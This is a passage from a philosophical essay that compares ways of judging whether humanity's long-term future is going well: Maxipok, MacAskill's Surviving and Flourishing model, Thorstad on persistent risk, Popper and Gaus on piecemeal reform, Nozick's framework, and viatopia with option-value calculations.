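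Anyone who does think that the effects of everything short of extinction fade has no reason to follow Maxipok either. They should try only to keep some civilisation of human origin going. If machines killed everyone and built their own civilisation, that would count as survival by this standard, so preventing an AI takeover would no longer be a priority. Most supporters of Maxipok would find that hard to accept.

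### Surviving times Flourishing

*Supplement* (MacAskill, 2026) uses nearly the same two quantities to compare kinds of work. *Surviving* (S) is the chance that humanity gets through this century without being locked into a future of almost no value. *Flourishing* (F) is the average value of the future if humanity survives, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. The value of the future is then roughly S × F.

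Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe, S, is 80%, and the value of the future if we avoid it, F, is 10% of the best possible. The expected value of the future is then S × F, or 0.08. Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.001, while raising F by one point adds 0.008, eight times as much. MacAskill prefers to compare equal proportional progress on the two problems. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 1% raises S from 0.8 to 0.802 and adds 0.0002. Cutting the shortfall from the best future by 1% raises F from 0.1 to 0.109 and adds 0.0072, 36 times as much.

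The table shows how many times greater the gain is from improving Flourishing than from improving Surviving. MacAskill gives the first four rows, and the last row applies the same formula to the view that most futures in which we survive will be nearly as good as possible.

| S | F | Raising each by one point | Reducing each shortfall by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 36 |
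| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 9,801 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

MacAskill puts the true figure at around 100, mainly because he thinks the best feasible future is far better than the futures people are likely to get. Someone with an easygoing bounded view might prefer the last row, where preventing catastrophe is the bigger problem. The model can therefore persuade only people who already accept that good futures usually fall far short of the best.

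MacAskill also points out that a world in need of rescue is probably in bad shape. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and F at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and F at 1%. The average F is initially 10%. If someone then prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, and the expected F falls to 1.9%. The rescue is therefore worth about a fifth of what it first seemed. But some technologies might make both an AI takeover and a superb future more likely, in which case the rescued world would be unusually promising.

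None of this shows how much a person could achieve. MacAskill guesses that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on Surviving, but also 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. Bunkers and stocks of protective equipment reduce the danger from a pandemic even if only one country has them, whereas rules about AI rights or distant galaxies may need international agreement. He thinks this difficulty is the most likely reason for the case for Flourishing to fail. He is more hopeful because work on AI takeover also looked hopeless a decade ago, and he was wrong to be sceptical of it. But fields that never made progress are easy to forget, so that one success is weak evidence that work on Flourishing will succeed too.

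### When survival might be worse than extinction

The model assumes F, the average value of a surviving future, is positive. If it were negative, raising the chance of survival would make things worse. Suppose a surviving future has a 90% chance of being worth 1 and a 10% chance of being worth −20. The average is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so each percentage point added to the chance of survival would lower the expected value by 0.011.

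MacAskill and Assadi imagine such a future, which they call *common-sense infernotopia*. People have used all the solar system's resources to support an enormous number of beings who live very long lives in excruciating pain. Suppose a technology could either end civilisation painlessly before this begins or make the hell ten times larger. If a hell ten times larger is ten times as bad, using the technology makes sense only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%.

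Many people accept that ten wonderful solar systems aren't ten times as good as one, but they find it much harder to believe that ten hellish ones aren't ten times as bad as one. Suppose they are right on both counts, that one wonderful solar system is close to the upper limit of goodness, and that each hellish one is as bad as the wonderful one is good. Humanity could reach about 10<sup>22</sup> star systems. Anyone who thinks there is more than a 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> chance that somebody will turn all of them into hells must then accept the alarming conclusion that survival is bad in expectation.

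People with *suffering-focused* views can reach a similar conclusion without assuming that goodness has an upper limit. They prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness, and some of them think that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. On that view, a future with trillions of happy people and one person in unending torment might be worse than an empty one.

The danger that the future will contain many lives not worth living depends on who controls the ability to end them, which a society could do something about. One reader doubted there would be many such lives, because people who preferred to die could end their lives. The reader's one exception was suffering created deliberately to threaten others. This view is too optimistic, because a caged hen can't end its life, and a digital mind might be unable to switch itself off if its owner didn't want it to.

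Bostrom's definition counts a permanent hell as an existential catastrophe, so someone who followed Maxipok would try to prevent it. But Maxipok treats every existential catastrophe as equally bad. A project that turned a future of endless torture into painless extinction would not make an OK outcome more likely, so someone who followed the rule strictly would see no point in it, although almost everyone would prefer extinction to endless torture. MacAskill's model avoids this problem by counting futures of vast suffering under Flourishing, where it matters how bad they are.

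People who think survival is bad in expectation also aren't obliged to seek extinction. Killing people would still violate their rights, and it may be easier to make hells less likely than to end civilisation without causing any of the suffering these views condemn. They can also doubt any estimate that gives something one chance in 10<sup>22</sup>.

### What one century of safety is worth

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges Maxipok on different grounds. In *High risk, low reward*, he accepts most of the ethical beliefs of defenders of existential risk reduction, but argues that if the risk is high and stays high, preventing a catastrophe would gain less than they think, because something else would probably destroy humanity soon afterwards.

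In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and each century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. If humanity survives this century, the expected total value, including this century's, is *v*/*r*. Removing this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *r*, so the expected gain is *r* × *v*/*r* = *v*, the value of one century.

Cutting the risk by a given fraction for one century is worth the same however large the risk is. If the risk is 20% a century, removing it for one century prevents a fairly likely disaster, but the future it saves is worth only five centuries. If the risk is 1%, the future is worth 100 centuries, but the disaster was unlikely. Halving the risk for one century gains half a century's value in both cases. A project that cut this century's risk by a trillionth would gain a trillionth of a century's value, and Thorstad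 thinks lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

Society C, which runs a 1% risk of ruin every century, gains far more from a lasting reduction in risk than from a temporary one. Halving the risk for a single century gains 0.5*v*. Halving it permanently raises the value of C's future from 99*v* to 199*v*, a gain of 100*v*. Permanent reductions help less when the risk is higher. At 20% a century, reducing the risk by a tenth in every century from now on would gain only about 0.56*v*.

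Thorstad also considers centuries that get better over time, perhaps because more people are alive and live longer. Suppose value grows steadily, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one and the hundredth a hundred times as much. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth half a present century when the risk *r* is 20%, and 50 present centuries when *r* is 0.2%. Growth therefore makes prevention more valuable, but far more so when the risk is low than when it is high.

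The best way to reconcile a high risk of catastrophe with the view that preventing it has enormous value is to suppose that humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", which will soon end. The table assumes a 20% risk per century until that period ends. It shows how many centuries' worth of value would be gained by reducing this century's risk by a tenth.

| How long the danger lasts | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
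|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. The first is in danger only for the weekend, so it makes sense to spend almost everything on surviving it. The second is in danger all year, will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to make their remaining time as happy as possible.

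Thorstad doubts that humanity's danger will end soon. Some writers hope that people will become wiser or more united. But uniting the world would multiply the number of people the Chinese and Indian governments care about by less than seven, because each country already has more than 15% of the world's population. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that as people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that new technology, not consumption, causes most of the danger, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Even if spending heavily on safety would be best for the world, each country would prefer others to pay.

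He sets aside the possibility that AI will end the danger, because it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a serious omission, since many of the people he argues against expect exactly that. If AI could enforce a constitution forever, as MacAskill and Assadi think, perhaps it could also enforce a ban on bioweapons forever.

Persistent danger also reduces the value of other long-term improvements. In the simplest model, if the risk is 20% a century, making every future century 5% better is worth only 0.2*v*, less than the *v* gained by removing the risk for one century. At 1% a century, the same improvement is worth almost 5*v*. The improvement and the removal of risk are worth the same when the risk is just under 5% a century. Someone who thinks the danger is great and will never end therefore can't use Thorstad's argument to justify switching from preventing catastrophe to improving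 the distant future. They have more reason to help people alive now.

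## Designing an ideal society or improving the present one step by step

The minimal criterion covers only what a society should avoid. Someone who wants a positive standard could judge a society by how close it is to an ideal one, or by whether it is getting better. These standards can rank societies differently. If the ideal scores 100, a country that has slipped from 85 to 80 is closer to it than a country that has climbed from 20 to 40, but only the second has improved.

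### What an ideal is for

An ideal can help people choose a direction. *What if AI development goes well*, an essay on AI governance, uses the future of work as an example. People who want machines to do only the dull jobs should support machines that assist workers, while those who would rather nobody had to work should plan for a basic income. Imagining an ideal is useful even if machines never do every job, because people who discover how much they want leisure can look for ways to share it more evenly now.

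Ideals also motivate people and help them criticise the present. In *Utopia* (1516), Thomas More mocked what Europeans would do to get gold by describing a society that makes chamber pots out of it. Kingsley Widmer, in *Utopia and Liberty*, recommends treating utopias as counter-arguments of this kind rather than taking them literally.

An ideal can serve as a success criterion only if someone can say which of two imperfect societies is closer to it. Amartya Sen noted that a person who prefers red wine to white may still prefer either to a mixture, although the mixture is in one sense closer to red wine than the white is. Similarly, a society can gain a feature of the ideal and become worse when its features affect each other. Suppose the ideal town has competing firms and clean air. A real town has a single factory, which pollutes and keeps its output low so that it can charge high prices.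 If a rival factory opens, the town gains one feature of the ideal, but output and smoke both increase, and the residents may be worse off.

### Popper on blueprints and violence

Karl Popper distinguished *utopian engineering*, which rebuilds a whole society to fit a blueprint, from *piecemeal engineering*, which fixes the worst known problems one at a time. In *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 address in Brussels, he traces the utopian approach to the tempting argument that an action is rational only if it serves an end, so rational politicians must decide on their final end, the ideal state, before they do anything else. He thinks this approach leads to violence in roughly four steps.

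1. No scientific method can show which ideal is right, so some disagreements about it will survive any amount of argument.
2. A blueprint can guide a whole society only if everyone works from the same one. Utopians must therefore win over their rivals or crush them.
3. Building the ideal takes a long time, and people may change their minds on the way. If the goal changes, the sacrifices already made may have led in the wrong direction.
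4. To keep the goal fixed, utopians have to suppress criticism and, as far as they can, even the memory of other ideals.

Popper accepted ambitious reform, and he hoped for an international court and police force. But he objected to treating living people as a stage on the way to a better society, and insisted that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations".

*The Open Society and Its Enemies* gives another reason to improve society step by step. If rulers change everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result, and people who are suffering may be too frightened to complain. In China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported harvests far bigger than the real ones. The state took grain based on those figures, and tens of millions of people starved.

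The argument from disagreement is less convincing than the argument from knowledge. *What if AI development goes well* argues that people can treat an ideal as a possible destination and revise it when they think of something better. Popper expected that revising the goal would waste the earlier steps, but schools and drains that a government builds in pursuit of a socialist paradise are still useful if the goal changes. Piecemeal reformers also face disagreements that argument doesn't settle. Americans, for example, have fought over abortion for decades without needing a blueprint for a whole society.

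The size of what utopians promise gives them a special reason to be ruthless. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that if a perfect society would make everyone happy forever, almost any sacrifice would be justified to reach it. Somebody who wouldn't hurt anyone for a better tax system might kill for a perfect society. As a pluralist, Berlin also believed that no society could fully achieve every good, so the victims would have died for something impossible.

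Many people have tried to build an ideal society without killing anyone. In 1825 the industrialist Robert Owen founded New Harmony, a cooperative community in Indiana that he hoped the world would copy. The residents quarrelled, and when the community collapsed within about two years, they moved away. Much of the danger of an ideal therefore comes from its supporters' power to make other people join and stay.

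### Utopias that later readers dislike

In Thomas More's *Utopia*, people keep slaves and need permission to travel, and wives kneel before their husbands to confess their faults. Gizmodo's *The 9 Worst Utopias Ever Created* lists the book first, though it says the free health care and religious freedom sound good. In the Forethought essay on viatopia, MacAskill argues that since Plato's *Republic*, people in every generation have felt sure they knew what a perfect society would look like, and their descendants have found obvious mistakes. He expects any utopia designed today to look just as bad later.

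Either More or his modern readers must be wrong about his ideal society, and it may be the modern readers. Both felt confident, so confidence in an ideal society is poor evidence that it is good.

Parts of these utopias have lasted better than the whole. Citizens in More's *Utopia* work six hours a day and have good public hospitals, and few readers object to either. The society also keeps slaves, which a reformer can leave out when borrowing single ideas but would have to accept when adopting the whole design.

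### Karnofsky's survey

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes testing whether any utopia has broad appeal. He collected descriptions from existing books, wrote some of his own, and showed the most promising ones to several hundred people in an online survey. None averaged 4 or higher on a 5-point scale.

A utopia centred on freedom scored best. Its people can do whatever they like as long as they don't interfere with anyone else's life, and technology has made them all rich enough to afford whatever they want. This surprised Karnofsky, because the respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left. A utopia he had written around government scored very badly.

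The description of the winning utopia also says that everyone feels happy and has strong friendships, so people may have been voting for friendship and wealth. A version that didn't mention happiness, wealth or fulfilment reportedly still came third, which suggests that freedom was part of the appeal. The government utopia may have failed partly because of how Karnofsky described it. A few hundred mostly left-wing volunteers also can't represent humanity.

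The averages also don't show how much respondents disagree. A utopia that half of them rate 5 and half rate 2 averages 3.5, as does one that half rate 4 and half rate 3. The first would delight half the population, while the second would leave everyone fairly satisfied. Someone who wants to know whether a single society could suit everybody needs to know how the ratings were distributed.

Karnofsky argues that detailed utopias sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they contain no conflict, and people bond by teasing each other and getting through difficulties together. They sound homogeneous because an author can describe only a few ways of living, and alien because readers value many things about their own lives that no author would think to include. His example is B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* (1948), whose characters work four hours a day and spend the rest on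 music, tennis and other pastimes. Each detail sounds like an improvement, but Karnofsky pictures fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain, and the rule against saying thank you makes that impression worse.

He thinks the descriptions are at fault, not the societies. An accurate description of the present would have horrified most people a thousand years ago, even though he thinks life is much better now. His explanation is plausible for "alien", since strangeness wears off. It's less plausible for "dull", because people who worry about losing their purpose when machines solve every problem are worried about the society itself, however well someone describes it.

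Single features scored much higher. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky reports that "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" each averaged at least 4.5. All three describe the absence of something bad, as Popper would have predicted. They are also easier to like than a whole society because readers can imagine everything else as they please.

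### Nozick's framework for utopia

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick lists several dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and the reader's parents, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He thinks not, so he proposes an ideal that doesn't prescribe a way of life. People would form whatever communities they liked, and the only shared institution would be a framework that protected everyone's rights, including the right to leave. Communities could be as strict as their members wanted, for example by banning private property or requiring prayer five times a day.

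Nozick also argued that nobody knows enough to design the best community in advance, but that people can try many, abandon the bad ones and copy the good ones. He called this a *filter* and contrasted it with *design*. On this view, the framework both lets different people live together and helps them discover good societies.

The filter works only if people can leave without losing too much. Suppose a woman's life in her community is worth 40 to her, and life in another would be worth 70. If she lost nothing by moving, her leaders would have to make her life worth about 70 to keep her. But if moving meant a loss of 35, because she would give up her house and rarely see her sisters, she would be better off staying. Her leaders could then let the value of her life there fall to 35 before she had any reason to go.

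People who leave real communities can face losses like these. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that members expelled from a Hutterite colony for changing their religion had no right to a share of its property, although they had worked there for years without owning anything. The framework could require communities to pay people who leave, but money can't make up for losing a family. A community that shares everything would also have to keep enough money to pay departing members, which would make sharing everything harder.

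Technology could make it easier to leave a society, but it could also make the right to leave pointless if people can no longer imagine wanting to. In Karnofsky's version of the framework, people start in a waiting room with doors to different worlds. They may choose to forget that the room exists, provided that they return to it after ten years and can choose again. The permanent rulers of Society B, where people are contented, might happily agree to open its borders, because they could design people who never wanted to cross them.

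Children are a bigger problem because they never chose their community. Nozick said that somebody must make sure they learn about the alternatives, even if their parents think it important that they don't. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. Justice Douglas objected that nobody had asked most of the children. Karnofsky's most popular utopia has the same problem, since it lets people choose "the education their children receive", which may let parents limit their children's freedom.

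Some communities won't survive if the framework's officials require every child to learn to read, meet outsiders and hear about other religions, but without that requirement some adults will have a right to leave that they were never able to use. I think the case for the requirement is stronger, because the argument for the framework depends on people choosing their communities. But an ideal that includes this requirement prescribes part of a way of life. It also has to include some safety rules, since a community that made deadly viruses in private could kill people in all the others.

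### Better than before

In Popper's own method, reformers choose the most urgent evil, attack it directly, and try to persuade other people to help. They don't need a picture of the whole society. His examples include a minimum income to end poverty, and hospitals and medical schools to fight disease. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he explained that piecemeal reforms can be large, and that they differ from utopian ones mainly in the reformers' caution and readiness for surprises.

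Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined the word *protopia* for a society that is slightly better each year than the year before. He accepts that new technologies cause nearly as many problems as they solve, but thinks the small net gain adds up. If life improved by 1% a year, it would be 2.7 times as good after a century. But if one of those years instead made life 70% worse, people would end the century about 20% worse off than they started. So protopians have a strong reason to care about rare disasters.

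Sen defended step-by-step comparison in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). Believing that the *Mona Lisa* is the best painting in the world doesn't help anyone choose between a Picasso and a Dalí, and people can make that choice without deciding which painting is best. Similarly, people who would never agree on a perfectly just society could agree that ending slavery made a society more just. Sen didn't think people could rank every pair of societies, but he thought they could rank enough pairs to know what to do next.

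Sen's argument works better as advice than as a test of success. Britain was richer and healthier in 1900 than in 1780, so it had improved. That would still be true if it had reached the same point with twice as much child labour, or with none. To judge whether industrialisation went well, we have to compare it with what else could have happened, as well as with the past. These alternatives don't have to be perfect, so this adds to Sen's view without contradicting it.

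### Low peaks and distant ones

Suppose height stands for how good a society is. MIT Physics' *Good Enough Versus Even Better* describes a climber who follows the rule "always ascend". She gets higher at first but may end up on top of a foothill, where every step leads down, with a much higher mountain across the valley. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus used this picture in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) to ask when people need an ideal at all.

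Low peaks exist because institutions depend on each other. Imagine a town where houses are scattered and most people drive. The table compares two thirty-year plans for the town, with a score for life there in each decade.

| | Improve what is there | Score | Rebuild around trams | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 50 | | 50 |
| First decade | Widen the roads | 55 | Build flats near the centre | 42 |
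| Second decade | Add car parks | 60 | Turn some road lanes into tram lines | 65 |
| Third decade | Improve the traffic lights | 62 | Add more lines, with shops beside them | 85 |

Every change in the road plan is an improvement, but the plan ends at 62. Building flats alone would then jam the roads, and adding trams alone would leave them running half empty past the scattered houses. To improve further, the town would have to make both changes, and whichever came first would make things worse for a while.

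Even if everything goes as planned, someone who lives in the town only for the first two decades does worse under the tram plan, with a total of 107 against 115 under the road plan. The tram plan overtakes the road plan only in the third decade, when its total reaches 192 against 177. Under Popper's rule against sacrificing a generation, the town would have to compensate the people who sat in the traffic, perhaps by borrowing against the later gains.

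The planners may also be wrong. Suppose the town stays at 42 if the trams fail. Judged only by where the town ends up, the tram plan is worth trying if its chance of success is above about 47%. If success would bring the town to 65 instead of 85, that chance has to be above about 87%.

Gaus thinks we should expect mistakes like this because people understand societies similar to their own much better than very different ones. Each further change interacts with the others. A planner who is 90% sure of each of ten independent predictions has about a 35% chance of getting them all right. *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems* (Gaus, 2018) restates his result that people whose institutions interact in this way will almost certainly face what he calls "The Choice" between local improvements in justice and the pursuit of the ideal.

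An ideal is useful only if the landscape is moderately rugged. On a single smooth hill, people who keep going up will reach the top whether or not they can see it. If heights were random, the land near the highest peak would be no better than anywhere else, so getting closer would bring no benefit until people arrived. On a moderately rugged landscape, people can use an ideal to judge which valley is worth crossing to reach higher ground.

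*Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) explains why Gaus thought that asking more people to look for the ideal society would help less than it seems. People who think alike notice few of the alternatives, while a more varied group notices more but disagrees about what it is looking for. According to Niskanen Center's *Political idealism leads us astray*, Gaus concluded that Sen is more right than wrong. In *More On Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal*, the philosopher John Holbo (2016) summarises the advice as climbing whatever mountain you are on, since you probably can't see the highest one from there.

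The advice to change society step by step is too cautious when another society has already shown that the alternative works. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right overnight in 1967. A gradual change, with some drivers switching before others, would have caused deadly crashes. The Swedes could already see that driving on the right worked in Norway and Finland. Without such an example, it is hard to judge whether an alternative is better, even in small cases. MIT Physics uses the QWERTY keyboard as an example of a design that small changes can't improve, and the Dvorak layout as a better one, but in 1990 the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that the evidence for Dvorak's superiority was poor.

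The mountain range metaphor can also mislead. David Wiens (2017), in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, argues that it obscures the question of how people justify ideals. An abolitionist who held that nobody may own another person relied on an ideal without comparing distant societies to see which was best. Wiens also argues that the society Gaus prefers, an "Open Society" in which people with different ideals live together, resembles the ideals that Gaus wants to dismiss.

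New technology makes any picture of the ideal society less reliable still, because it changes how well different social arrangements work. A Dutch reformer planning family life in 1950 would not have accounted for the contraceptive pill, and thirty years later the plan would have been badly out of date. A society that can't improve through small steps in one decade can therefore find that it can in the next. That is a reason to be slower to sacrifice a generation's welfare for a distant ideal that may no longer be the best one by the time anyone reaches it.

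### Many urgent problems at once

MacAskill objects that piecemeal repair can't set priorities when many huge problems arrive together, as he expects they will if companies build superintelligence. Governments would have to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner, or to slow it down and invest in security and better judgement. He thinks people who only fix urgent problems would have no way to decide, or would choose quick gains over long-term ones.

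The best reply is that setting priorities requires comparisons but not an ideal. A nurse in an emergency department decides who sees the doctor first without a theory of perfect health. She considers how badly off each patient is, how quickly they are getting worse and whether treatment would help. A government can compare problems in the same way. Suppose one problem kills 100,000 people a year and will be just as easy to fix next year, while another has a 5% chance of killing 10 million people this year unless somebody fixes it now. Waiting a year would lead to 100,000 deaths from the first problem and an expected 500,000 from the second, so the government should start with the second. Bostrom made this kind of comparison when he calculated the best date to launch superintelligence. His answer depended on whose lives counted and how much, but not on a description of a perfect society.

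The reply works for problems that already have victims or soon will, but less well for decisions that hurt nobody yet, such as who gets to own other solar systems or how many votes a mind that can copy itself should have. Popper relied on evils being "with us here and now", so that people who suffer from them can describe them. Nobody can yet describe the suffering that a bad division of solar systems would cause, and by the time somebody could, the division might be permanent.

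Step-by-step reform takes time because reformers have to try something, watch what happens and correct it. British governments had decades to notice how factory work harmed children. If changes as large as industrialization came every year, then by the time reformers could judge one policy, three others would have replaced it.

A follower of Popper can extend his method by counting the loss of the ability to correct mistakes among the most urgent evils. This fits Popper's own views, since he valued democracy mainly because it lets people remove bad rulers without bloodshed. Preventing Society B would then be one of the highest priorities, however happy its people were, because they could never repair their government. Reformers would also have a reason to delay permanent decisions about space or digital minds, even before those decisions had any victims. MacAskill would probably welcome this,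 but he would say that anyone who plans that far ahead is no longer fixing problems one at a time.

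## Keeping good futures open while the goal is unsettled

A society can plan far ahead without knowing where it wants to end up. MacAskill's Forethought essay on viatopia gives the examples of a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but can see that a good education will help, and of travellers lost in the wilderness who can climb to higher ground and look around. On this view, a transformation is going well so far if people can still find out what a good future would be and then reach it.

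### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord hopes for a future in three stages. People first reduce the risk of existential catastrophe to a very low level and keep it there. They then spend a long time working out what is worth having, which he and MacAskill call the *long reflection*. They leave choices they can't take back, such as how to settle other galaxies, until after that.

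Suggestions for how long this should take vary widely. Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, quotes "centuries (or more)" from Ord and perhaps a million years from MacAskill. In a podcast interview quoted by Stocker in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating the meaning of life for 10,000 years, which he thought was almost nothing if humanity might last for billions of years. If humanity lasts one billion years, the debate would take up the same share of that time as seven hours of an eighty-year life.

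His main reason is that clever and morally serious people have been confidently wrong. Aristotle defended slavery because he thought some people could live well only if others were slaves. People today probably hold some beliefs that are just as bad, without knowing which ones. If they settled the galaxies before finding out, they would take those beliefs with them.

### Viatopia and its ingredients

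MacAskill now treats the long reflection as only one form that viatopia could take. Nozick's framework of many communities that people are free to leave could be another. To say what any viatopia would need, he borrows from John Rawls, who called the things that rational people want, whatever else they want, *primary goods*. Health, wealth and freedom of thought are examples. MacAskill's *societal primary goods* are things that would benefit a society whatever future its people were aiming for:

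- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

He adds some conditions that would help a society steer. It should keep a wide variety of futures possible and encourage people to reflect on their values. Better arguments should win out over time, and decisions should give people as much as possible of what they value. The arrangement should also be hard to overturn.

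Society B, with its contented people and permanent rulers, could have every primary good. It is rich, technically advanced and peaceful, and it runs hardly any risk. It fails only the steering conditions, so those conditions are the main way to tell a waystation from a dead end.

MacAskill calls the list provisional and promises later essays on what viatopia would look like in practice. Forethought's *William MacAskill* lists his articles up to April 2026. They include work on world government and on an international project to build advanced AI, but no second essay under the name viatopia.

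In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, a footnoted version of the original essay, MacAskill (2026) gives a stricter definition, under which a viatopia has an expected value at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. An outcome means a society's whole history, so someone who thinks that no future imposed by a dictator can be near-best can reflect that in the value they assign.

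Under this definition, a society with a 55% chance of the best feasible future and a 45% chance of extinction would qualify, even though very low risk is one of the societal primary goods. MacAskill suggests another definition for people who don't think futures can have numerical values. It requires a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one, so the same society would not qualify.

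Goldstein and Salib (2026) raise a related worry about the threshold in *Liberalism Forever*. They imagine a small group with good morals that could seize power and end democracy. The coup has a 20% chance of working, and if it does, the society will be worth 50% of the maximum. Keeping markets and democracy is certain to produce a society worth 45%. The expected value of the coup is 10%, compared with 45% for democracy, but only the coup offers any chance of a viatopia. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which option a believer in viatopia should choose.

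MacAskill could reply that a success criterion doesn't have to be a rule for acting. That seems right, but he also wants viatopia to be a "north star" for real decisions. If people should choose whatever has the highest expected value, they should keep the democracy, and the 50% line wouldn't affect the choice.

### When waiting is worth the cost

The case for keeping futures open depends on *option value*, which is the value of being able to choose later with better information. The following example uses made-up numbers. A society can commit now to its present values, which are as likely to be wrong as right. Committing is worth 100 if they are right and 20 if they are wrong, or 60 on average. The society could instead wait and reflect. Waiting costs 10, and the society then chooses rightly 80% of the time, so waiting is worth:

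0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 − 10 = 74

If the society also faces a 20% risk of losing everything while it waits, the value of waiting falls to 0.8 × 84 − 10, or about 57. That is less than the 60 from committing now, so the society would do better to commit. The table gives the value of waiting under other assumptions, for comparison with the same 60.

| Chance of choosing rightly after reflection | No risk while waiting | 10% risk | 20% risk |
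|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 | 51 | 44 |
| 80% | 74 | 66 | 57 |
| 100% | 90 | 80 | 70 |

Waiting is worthwhile only if reflection is reliable and the wait is safe. If reflection is 80% reliable, the risk of waiting has to stay below about 17%, and if it is only 60% reliable, waiting isn't worthwhile even when it is perfectly safe. A society that is already more than 87.5% sure of its values shouldn't wait even for reflection that never goes wrong. People who feel sure that their religion or philosophy is true therefore have little reason to want a long reflection for their own sake, though they might accept one to stop somebody else from committing first.

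In deciding how long to wait before committing to its values, a society should count only the risk that waiting adds. Society C runs a 1% chance of ruin every century. If committing would somehow end that danger, the accumulated risk from waiting would pass 17% after about 1,800 years and reach about 63% after 10,000. If the danger would continue either way, it is a much weaker reason to hurry. Ord avoids most of this problem by putting safety before reflection.

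How much we lose by waiting also depends on whose losses count. Because the universe is expanding, the part of it that humanity could ever reach shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, by Ord's estimate. Someone who mainly cares about how much of the universe we can reach would therefore lose about two millionths of it in a 10,000-year wait. But a seventy-year-old woman who hopes new medicine will keep her alive could die during a twenty-year wait that delayed the medicine.

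### Whether everyone wants the same means

Philosophers began to doubt Rawls's list soon after he published it. In 1973 Thomas Nagel objected that wealth and liberty are more useful for some ways of life than for others. Both help someone who wants to get ahead by her own efforts more than someone whose idea of a good life depends on a whole community sharing it. Rawls had pointed out that nobody has to accept more wealth than they want. A Franciscan friar, for example, can give his share away.

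That answer works less well for a whole society. An Amish farmer can refuse to buy a car, but he still has to drive his buggy on roads full of cars. In *Hind Swaraj* (1909), Gandhi argued that machinery was ruining India and that people who get more only want more. For someone who agrees with him, material abundance doesn't help with every future a society might aim for, because it makes a simple and self-restrained one harder to reach.

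Technology changes what people value, so after two centuries of abundance there may be nobody left who wants Gandhi's future. MacAskill could reply that a rich society can choose to live simply, whereas a poor one can't choose to be rich. That is true in principle, but the rich society would have this option only in the sense that the contented people of Society B have the option of wanting something else. So the claim should be only that these goods help with most of the futures people now want, and that some of them make a few futures less likely.

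The philosopher David Mathers, commenting on the essay, asks why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill argues against utopias because past designs look terrible to later readers, but lists of means can become dated in the same way. A European writing such a list in 1516 might well have included religious unity as something any well-ordered society would need. MacAskill's own list looks a lot like a prosperous liberal democracy.

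Mathers's point weakens the case for viatopia but doesn't defeat it, because it's easier to recover from a mistake about a waystation than from one about the final goal. If a society has kept its options open, people who find that something on the list was harmful can remove it. This makes the steering conditions even more important, since they determine whether anyone can make the correction.

Mathers also noticed that the essay didn't mention concentrated power or wealth. In a later interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill said he was "very pro distribution of power", partly because the people who fight their way to total power tend to be the wrong sort, and partly because people reflect better when equals argue with them. Distributed power seems to belong on the list, because a ruler who answers to nobody could satisfy most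 of the other conditions one year and abolish them the next.

### Protecting the process

MacAskill compares viatopia to the convention that wrote the United States Constitution in 1787. He says the convention locked in a way of deliberating that left room for experiment, without locking in a particular result. The comparison is useful, but it also counts against him because the delegates did lock in some results. They barred any amendment that would stop the import of slaves before 1808, and they gave every state equal votes in the Senate, which no state can lose without its consent. Amendments need three quarters of the states, so today the thirteen smallest, with less than 5% of the population, could block a change that everyone else wanted. Americans eventually abolished slavery by amendment, but only after a civil war.

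Anyone who protects a process has to decide how hard it should be to change. If a bare majority can abolish elections, one bad year could end them, but if nobody can ever change the rules, the society is stuck with its founders' mistakes.

Keeping most options open also means closing some. John Stuart Mill thought the law was right not to enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because that person would be using his freedom to give up all his later freedom. Similarly, a society that forbids its people to vote for permanent rulers closes one future, Society B, to keep the rest open. The waystation therefore can't be neutral, and a person who thinks B is the best possible society could fairly complain about that.

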